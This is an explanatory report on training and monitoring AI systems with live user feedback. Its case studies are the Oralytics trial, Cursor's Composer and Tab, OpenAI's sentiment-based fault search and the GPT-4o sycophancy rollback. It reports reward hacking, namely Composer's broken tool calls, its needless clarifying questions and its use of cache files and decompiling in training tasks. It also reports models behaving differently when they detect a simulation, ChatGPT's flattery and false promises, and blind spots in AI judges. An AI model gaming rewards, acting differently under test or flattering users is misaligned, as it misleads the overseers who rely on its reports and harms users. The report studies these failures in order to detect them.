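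That registration describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. The system that Gullapalli and colleagues describe is simpler. It sends a prompt with a fixed chance of 0.5 and adapts only the timing:

prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

If the app expects someone to brush at 8:00, with an uncertainty of one hour, and α is 0.5, it schedules the prompt for 7:30. Someone who brushes at less regular times gets the prompt further ahead of the expected time, so it is less likely to arrive too late.

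In early results from 20 participants, the adaptive time fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time on days when people brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times people had set themselves. The gain was 14 percentage points with a five-hour window, but was not statistically significant with a window of two hours or less. The comparison may slightly favour the new method, because its timing looks better when people brush in response to a prompt. There are no results yet on whether people brush more.

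### What carries over to commercial products

Any company that lets an agent learn from its users can copy the basic routine of deciding in advance what counts as an emergency, preparing a fallback for each step, recording which version made each decision, and agreeing on who calls whom. The late prompts suggest also checking whether the agent's actions reach people at a useful moment.

A chatbot would need a different fallback from Oralytics, which could choose at random because it had only two actions, both harmless. A chatbot can write almost anything, so its fallback would be an earlier checkpoint that the company has already tested. This range of possible outputs also makes limits harder to set, because software cannot count bad advice the way it counts prompts per week.

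The resampling test works well for small algorithms, such as one that decides when to send notifications. Retraining a large language model 500 times would cost far too much, but a company could instead train a few copies of a small model on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled at random. If these copies appear to adapt to different users as much as the real model does, the real model's apparent personalisation is probably noise.

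Consent is the largest difference between the trial and a commercial product. *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), the trial's public registration, states that participants had to accept ten weeks of automatic data collection at home. They knew that they were in a study with a fixed end. People who use a commercial product may have accepted its terms without realising that their reactions train it, and the people affected by what it writes haven't agreed to anything. The registration also states that the trial didn't study a regulated medical device, while a commercial health app may have to follow rules for devices that change after approval.

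With 79 participants in Oralytics, staff could check every person's prompts each day, but the algorithm had little data to learn from. A product with ten million daily users would have plenty of data, but if faults affected 2% of them, as in Oralytics, that would be 200,000 people a day. Automatic checks would have to replace the daily review of every person, while staff read a sample and followed up on alerts.

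The trial also had a fixed protocol, because its funder, the US National Institutes of Health, requires researchers to register trials in advance and because changes partway through make the results harder to interpret. The weekly updates could change the policy, but the reward, the types of prompt and the facts the algorithm used stayed the same. This makes it much easier to work out why behaviour changed than in a product whose owners may alter the reward, the system prompt and the interface in the same week. But because the protocol was fixed, the app kept sending prompts at the wrong times until the trial ended. A company could and should have corrected the timing as soon as it noticed, provided it recorded the date and treated the data before and after as two separate periods.

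## What companies measure in live products

Few companies publish what they measure in their live products. Cursor and OpenAI have done so in some detail, but outsiders can't rerun their analyses because the conversations are private. Both companies were also describing their own products, so their admissions of faults are probably more reliable than their reports of improvements.

### How Composer learned from its users

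In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described real-time RL for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Most developers of coding agents still take user feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Cursor's whole cycle took about five hours:

1. Software in the editor recorded how users responded to the current checkpoint.
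2. Cursor converted these interactions, which came to billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), into rewards.
3. A training step adjusted all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint took a set of fixed tests, including one called CursorBench.
5. If it did not do significantly worse than before, Cursor released it.

The cycle is short so that the model trains on actions taken by its current version. This kind of training makes a model's own successful actions more probable, so it works best on that data. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data are noisy, so each training step needs a large batch.

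CursorBench takes its tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies both a task and a correct solution. The requests are short and often vague, as real ones are. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives medians of 390 characters per request and 181 changed lines per solution. Engineers update the tasks every few months to keep up with how people use the product.

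A fixed test is useful only if its answers stay out of the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an earlier copy of the company's code was accidentally included in the model's training data, which gave it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

Cursor also compares versions on live traffic, because code can look correct to an automatic grader and still be worse to work with. It ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people who used "Auto", the setting in which Cursor chooses the model:

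| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of replies used to get a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be about 9.7%. A test would need roughly 144,000 independent replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Cursor has enough traffic for that, so chance is not the main worry. All three measures improved together, which is encouraging, but they may not be separate evidence, because people may complain less about a faster agent even if its code is no better.

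Cursor uses similar measures to test its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message for signs of whether the agent did its job. Moving on to another feature suggests that it did, while pasting an error report suggests that it didn't. Neither measure would detect a security flaw that nobody has noticed.

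### Two cases of reward hacking

Composer learned to make broken tool calls. A tool call is a request to the surrounding software, for example to open a file, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, an attempt with valid calls at a task Composer completes 30% of the time earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Training made the failed attempts less probable, so broken calls became relatively more probable. On a task with an 80% success rate, an attempt with valid calls earns 0.6 on average, so a broken call has no advantage. This fits Cursor's observation that the broken calls came on tasks where Composer was likely to fail.

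The average reward would have improved as a result. For example, with 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, the average starts at 0.40. If every hard task then ends in a broken call, only the easy tasks remain in the data and the average rises to 0.60, even though the agent completes 60 fewer tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call then scores −1, which is worse than the −0.4 for attempting a hard task.

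Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the broken calls, but a count of tool errors could have revealed them. Heule and Katz describe two kinds of alert for such errors. An error of unknown type always means a bug in the harness, so engineers get an alert when the rate of these errors for any tool passes a fixed limit. Other errors, such as invalid arguments or timeouts, are normal in small numbers and trigger an alert only when they far exceed the usual rate for that tool and model. Tool errors need a separate count because, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out, one failed call among hundreds has little effect on the reward for the whole task.

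Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so asking a question was safer whenever an edit was likely to go badly. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the formula, the reward never began to favour editing again, however rarely Composer edited, and the edit rate would have kept falling steeply.

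The share of edits that users keep would have moved in the wrong direction, as an invented example with 100 requests shows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy edits: made / kept | 70 / 63 | 70 / 63 |
| Risky edits: made / kept | 30 / 15 | 10 / 5 |
| Questions instead of edits | 0 | 20 |
| Share of edits kept | 78% | 85% |
| Requests that end in a kept edit | 78 | 68 |

Cursor's engineers caught the problem because they also tracked how often Composer made edits, which falls from 100% to 80% in this example. They then changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate. This made the rate a performance metric and therefore a weaker check, like Meta's emoji count.

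An edit rate can also fall because users have started asking more questions that need no edit. Testing the agent on fixed prompts can rule this out. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes two suitable tests, one with ambiguous requests and another with questions the agent should answer without editing the code.

### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL, but argue that it is also more likely to be caught. On a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. The argument assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", in which case increasing it makes the model better by definition.

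However, reward hacking happens precisely when that condition fails. The broken tool calls and needless questions probably annoyed users, but their annoyance did not lower the reward enough to stop either. The system had discarded the examples with broken calls, and asking a question produced no edit for users to undo. Engineers tracking a separate metric noticed that Composer was editing less.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations, as Cursor later did. Some of Composer 2.5's training tasks required the model to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another it decompiled Java code (turned compiled code back into a readable form) to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found both cases with AI monitoring tools. While training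 Composer 2, engineers noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal for everything, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such habits.

A better argument for live data is that good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the product. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in the two. Real users also do things that are hard to simulate, such as rewriting the agent's code a week later or cancelling their subscriptions.

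Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so code with a flaw that surfaced a month later would have earned the same reward as sound code. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours and get feedback less often, on complete results. This should make each judgement more informative, but a fault in the reward could take longer to show up.

Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing for failures that users notice quickly, and only if the company keeps some measures of user behaviour out of the reward. Even then, users encounter the reward hack before engineers can fix it.

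### The earlier system for Cursor Tab

Cursor first used real-time RL on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

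0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training teaches the model not to make a suggestion when the chance is lower. The actual reward also depended on the suggestion's size and whether it led to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers used to accept 30 out of 100 suggestions, they now accepted about 30 out of 79, and rejections fell from 70 to 49. Getting about as much help with fewer interruptions is a real improvement, but the acceptance rate alone makes it look as if programmers got more help. It also doesn't show whether the accepted code was any good.

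With so much traffic, Cursor could detect tiny changes in the acceptance rate almost immediately. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, the two hours or so between updates would produce over three million suggestions, and the standard error of a 30% acceptance rate would be about 0.025 percentage points. Cursor would still have to work out why the rate had changed.

Tab's reward doesn't penalize the agent for doing nothing, the same feature that caused trouble in Composer. This is sensible in Tab because the user hasn't asked for a suggestion and a bad one is distracting. A Composer user has asked for something, so avoiding the task is a failure. A team that reuses a reward in a new product should check what reward the agent gets for doing nothing.

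It is unclear whether Cursor still uses real-time RL. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*). The product became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Grok 4.5 learned partly from records of Cursor users' interactions, but the Grok 4.5 announcement and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describe reinforcement learning on constructed tasks and don't mention updates from live users. When Cursor released Grok 4.5, it said Composer 2.5 would remain available.

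### OpenAI's search for conversations that go badly

Most chatbot conversations leave no edit to keep or undo, and few users rate replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. It used internal reasoning models as judges to search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this. When the judges found a decline, they checked whether ChatGPT had helped cause it, explained the fault and quoted the evidence. They then grouped the faults into common themes, without having been told which faults to expect.

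Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges' diagnoses included these:

- A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, described a different earthquake and repeatedly insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area.
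- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.
- A user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake only became clear when the user ran the code and complained.
- ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, over eight consecutive turns, instead of doing the obvious next step.

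A reviewer who saw only one reply at a time would probably miss the repeated offers, because each is harmless by itself. The macro would also be hard to catch without seeing the user's next message.

Reviewers find more breaches in the same time if each conversation they read is twice as likely to contain one, but most breaches may be in conversations they don't read. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and breaches occur in 4% of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, the worsening group would contain 40 breaches and the others 180, so reviewers who read only the worsening group would miss 82% of breaches. With the same breach rates, they would find most breaches only if sentiment worsened in over a third of all conversations.

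Sheahan also used the judges to compare models. From conversation text alone, the judges detected more problems of tone in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o but fewer untrue statements, and better instruction-following in GPT-5.1. These results matched users' public comments and OpenAI's release notes. This match is a useful check that the judges respond to real differences, but it can't measure how many unknown faults they miss.

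### Why OpenAI kept sentiment out of the reward

OpenAI used sentiment to decide which conversations to inspect, and Sheahan states that it was not an optimisation target. Rewarding a model for users' good moods would penalise correct answers that upset people, such as one showing that a user's business plan will lose money. It would also favour flattery and reassurance, as rewards based on users' approval did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

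If ChatGPT were rewarded for users' good moods, it could also learn to keep people cheerful while misinforming them, and a worsening mood would no longer help anyone find the misinformation. A team can write a test for each fault the judges find, such as false promises of background work, and run those tests on new versions instead of rewarding good moods or picking checkpoints by them.

### How OpenAI tested the judges

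The test set combined real conversations with ones that people had created to provoke bad behaviour. It included harmless replies as well as faulty ones. The judges rated each fault from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and the researchers compared these ratings with labels from human experts. They also calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real faults) and recall (the share of real faults that the judge flags):

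F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model on both severity and F1, and o3 did better than o1. Giving a judge more time to reason also improved its severity ratings, but by less. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, was probably not good enough for this work, and expects models to keep improving.

The test set contained more faulty replies than normal traffic does, so precision will be lower in live use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half the test conversations are faulty, 94% of its flags are correct. If only 2% of live conversations are faulty, the figure drops to 25%, and reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also wrote the replies in the test, so GPT-5 was partly judging its own work. It may have missed some faults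 for the same reason it made them, although those misses would still lower its score, because experts labelled the replies.

### Harms that leave users content

This search can miss some harms, most obviously flattery, which people usually enjoy. It can also miss false beliefs, since conversations that seemed to instil them got good ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data, and growing dependence on a chatbot, which can feel pleasant for months. In each case the user might eventually become upset, but perhaps long after the conversation and with no reason to tell the chatbot.

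Harm to other people is even less likely to show up. One user in the study wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT repeatedly helped with increasingly aggressive tactics. The judges found this conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. In another, ChatGPT rewrote a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search picked it up only because the message described the sender's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". If a scammer had expressed no distress and received a polished message, the conversation would have looked like a normal, satisfactory one.

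The search also can't cover people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations, and it will find little in the conversations of those who leave without complaining. OpenAI could reduce the other gaps by having the same judges read a random sample of conversations in which the user's mood stayed the same or improved. That would also give an estimate of how many faults the sentiment search misses. The judges would still miss errors that come to light only after the user closes the chat, such as a wrong figure in a report, unless they could check the answers themselves.

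### Signals compared

No single signal covers every kind of failure, so a team needs several with different weaknesses. The delays below are typical but vary by product.

| Signal | What it shows | Delay | How an agent can game it | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Whether a user liked a reply | Seconds to minutes | Flattery | The many users who never rate; harm they haven't noticed |
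| Suggestions accepted | Whether a suggestion looked useful | Seconds | Suggesting only what is obvious | Code that people accept and later delete; help never offered |
| Edits kept | Whether the agent's work lasted | Hours to weeks | Avoiding difficult edits | Hidden bugs; good code that people replace for other reasons |
| Edit rate | Whether the agent acts or holds back | Hours | Making needless edits | Whether the edits are any good |
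| Dissatisfied follow-ups | Problems that users notice and mention | Minutes to hours | Hiding failures; giving in to users | People who leave without a word |
| Tool errors | Broken calls and software faults | Seconds | Avoiding tools that often fail | Valid calls that do the wrong thing |
| Latency | How long users wait | Seconds | Skipping checks | Quality |
| Return visits | Whether people keep using the product | Days to months | Encouraging attachment | Whether they benefit |
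| Fixed tests | Performance on the same tasks across versions | Hours, before release | Memorising leaked answers; behaving differently in tests | New kinds of work; users' experience |
| Worsening sentiment, checked by AI judges | Conversations in which the agent may have upset someone | Whenever the judges run | Flattery, if sentiment affects training or the choice of version | Contented users; harm to others |

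## A case report on misleading approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, largely because early users liked it. The company withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Most of the details in this section come from OpenAI's longer report of 2 May.

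### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes the release note as mentioning "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) records that he also admitted the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix.

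Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By OpenAI's own account, the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

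OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers made the quick change to the system prompt. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG. GG was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some in place.

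Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving odd emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits. The April update was live for only about four days, so it can't explain a pattern that began before it and continued through the summer.

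### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on a small share of users. One version, called HH, stood out and became the April update.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
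| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users; also answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return each day |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec included an instruction for models to avoid it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company hadn't yet made this work part of its launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

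The A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked, because training had already used thumbs ratings as a reward. A model that had learned to flatter would also score well on user preferences and return visits. People may find flattery harder to recognise in their own chats than in screenshots of someone else's, which could explain why test users liked a model that the public mocked.

Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI's report states that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the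 formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly precise description of the fault before launch.

### How small changes may have added up

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

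Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. A new thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.40 higher and has a weight of 0.3. A separate change to the training data halves the primary signal's preference for honesty, to 0.10. The honest reply's lead is then:

Thumbs reward only: 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.40 = +0.08

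Data change only: +0.10

Both changes: 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.40 = −0.02

Training favours the honest reply when either change is made alone, but the flattering one when both are made. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have approved each one, even with a good test for flattery, so they also needed to run that test on the combined model.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs ratings and that this reward model was too easy to exploit. He argues that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning optimizes the simplest one. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings in a chat always do both.

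Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that memory is hard to test because developers would have to invent users with realistic histories and could never cover everyone.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". The Times gave a more definite account, in which teams examined what went into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's report doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been a direct way to isolate that reward's effect.

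The earlier version already flattered users in March, and if the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery then. However, OpenAI's first explanation describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way. The thumbs reward probably made the April model worse, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

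### Why the numbers won

OpenAI's report doesn't name the person who approved the launch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The testers could object but couldn't stop the launch. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they were mostly about malicious users, and OpenAI used its measures of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. A model with a bad personality could therefore pass every check that could block its release.

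Lambert estimates that OpenAI had around a hundred or more signals, nearly all favourable, and says that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Commercial habits probably mattered too, since by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company.

Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He writes that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about user retention. His claim is compatible with the Times's account, because a company can favour clingy models without anyone training for clinginess, by building several versions and releasing the one that people return to most.

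OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and accepted that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It was right to admit this, because the early users had only said what they liked, and nobody had asked them whether the model was good for them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), proposing that expert testers get a veto unless someone can persuade them that the launch is safe. But new models often feel a bit odd, so a veto could hold up many good updates. A less restrictive rule would be to turn each tester's objection into a test. In this case, someone could have given the old and new versions 200 bad business ideas and counted how many each endorsed. An increase from 20% to 40% would be more than four standard errors, and the test might have taken an afternoon.

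### The first explanation

In its first post, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to "short-term feedback" and didn't mention the testers' doubts or the missing sycophancy test. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin", and Mowshowitz called it "paper thin".

The report of 2 May was much better received. Willison, a software developer, compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage, and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the plain admission about the missing test, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he asked what such a test would have shown. His question is fair because a score is useful only if the company has decided beforehand what score would stop a launch.

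Mowshowitz noticed that neither post promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The first post instead promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it could make matters worse if the chatbot gradually changes what satisfies them, as in the earlier video app example, where the longer test favoured the worse policy.

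### Which promises OpenAI kept

The two posts contained about a dozen promises, and outsiders can check only some of them.

- **Test for sycophancy before launch.** OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score that August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally.
- **Let behaviour problems block a launch.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before broader use inside the company. OpenAI introduced these for a model with dangerous hacking skills, so they say little about whether an unpleasant personality would now stop a release.
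- **Improve offline tests.** In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. The company later began replaying recent conversations with an unreleased model, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains. Software removes the old model's last reply, the new model writes another, and AI graders count the faults.
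- **Announce small updates.** OpenAI's release notes for February 2026 describe a change that made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". The company would probably have left this out a year earlier.
- **Offer a choice of personalities.** Users could choose among several by late 2025, including "candid" and "quirky".
- **Give more weight to hands-on testing.** This happens inside the company, and a launch that the testers had stopped would normally leave no public trace.

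Replaying conversations could have revealed the April fault if someone had looked for flattery, which was common enough to appear in a modest sample. The method's published list of 20 tracked behaviours includes emotional reliance but not sycophancy by name.

### Did later models flatter less?

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's measure. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the standard model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had already adjusted the summer version of GPT-4o used for comparison, so the improvement over the April version was probably larger.

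However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which made it a performance metric. The figures from live users are more convincing, but if the same grader produced them, they would miss any flattery it fails to detect. Mowshowitz worries in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter more subtly. Even so, he considered the change a large improvement in the short term, though he judged that GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn't great".

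The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Flattery also varies by subject. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These rates were unusually high, so a test made up mostly of other subjects could miss the problem.

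For OpenAI's newer models, the closest public evidence is about emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The GPT-5.6 system card provides the test results, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) provides the live rates and the forecast.

| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
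| Acceptable replies in a test with difficult simulated users | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Faulty replies per 100,000, forecast by replaying conversations | – | 10.6 |
| Faulty replies per 100,000 in live use | 12.6 | 32.1 |

The test and the forecast both pointed to an improvement, but the live rate rose about two and a half times. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the GPT-5.2 figure is based on only about 25 cases. The users may have changed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, between the two measurement periods, and some people who were attached to it may have moved to the newer model. The old conversations replayed in the forecast would not have included them. The forecast may also have been wrong because the simulation differed from the live product. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to such differences.

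The live rate for GPT-5.4 is still only about one reply in 3,100. On the same simulated-user test, the share of acceptable replies fell to 91.5% with GPT-5.5 and recovered to 95.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a good result for one model did not guarantee one for the next.

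## Tracing a change in behaviour to its cause

Attribution means finding what caused a change in behaviour. The remedy depends on the cause, because rolling back a model can remove a habit it learned in training but won't repair a faulty server. OpenAI's published figures are not enough to establish whether the model or its users caused the rise in emotional reliance under GPT-5.4.

### Possible causes and how to test for them

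| Possible cause | How to test for it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Run the old and new checkpoints on the same prompts with the same settings | Prompts that don't bring out the change |
| A reward | Check whether it scores replies with the behaviour higher; retrain without it | The reward may favour something that merely accompanies the behaviour |
| Training data | Search the data for the behaviour; retrain without those examples | The model might have learned the habit anyway |
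| System prompt | Remove one line at a time | Lines that do harm only in combination |
| Memory | Repeat the conversation from an empty account | Test accounts rarely have realistic histories |
| Serving fault | Run the same checkpoint on different hardware and software | Faults that affect only some requests |
| Different users or tasks | Run old conversations through the current system | Users would have responded differently to the new replies |
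| People noticing more | Count the behaviour in old logs by the same method | Logs that the company has deleted or may not read |

Most of these tests change one thing and keep everything else the same. Suppose rude replies rise from 2 to 6 per 1,000 between March and April, and a team runs both months' systems on both months' conversations:

| Rude replies per 1,000 | March conversations | April conversations |
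|---|---|---|
| March system | 2 | 3 |
| April system | 4 | 6 |

The new system alone adds 2 and the new conversations alone add 1. The remaining 1 appears only when the two are combined, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. The test also works only if the company has saved the old checkpoint, system prompt and serving software.

### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A word that someone has just noticed is more likely than most to have become more common, so these increases were a reason to keep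 watching, and OpenAI didn't find them especially alarming.

A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The mention rate of each group is proportional to its share of mentions divided by its share of responses:

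Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A general rise in the word's popularity would have spread more evenly. But the figure is still a correlation, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, and the prompt itself encourages playful language.

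OpenAI's decision to retire the personality in mid-March 2026 was closer to an experiment. If its former users saw goblins only as often as everyone else after that, total mentions should have dropped by about 66%. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking did drop, which suggests that the personality's prompt was bringing out the habit. But nobody assigned users at random, and removing a prompt can't show how the model acquired the habit.

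To find that out, OpenAI audited the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half. Because each comparison used replies to the same task, differences between tasks can't explain this result. But the creature replies may also have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the words. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same reply and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so.

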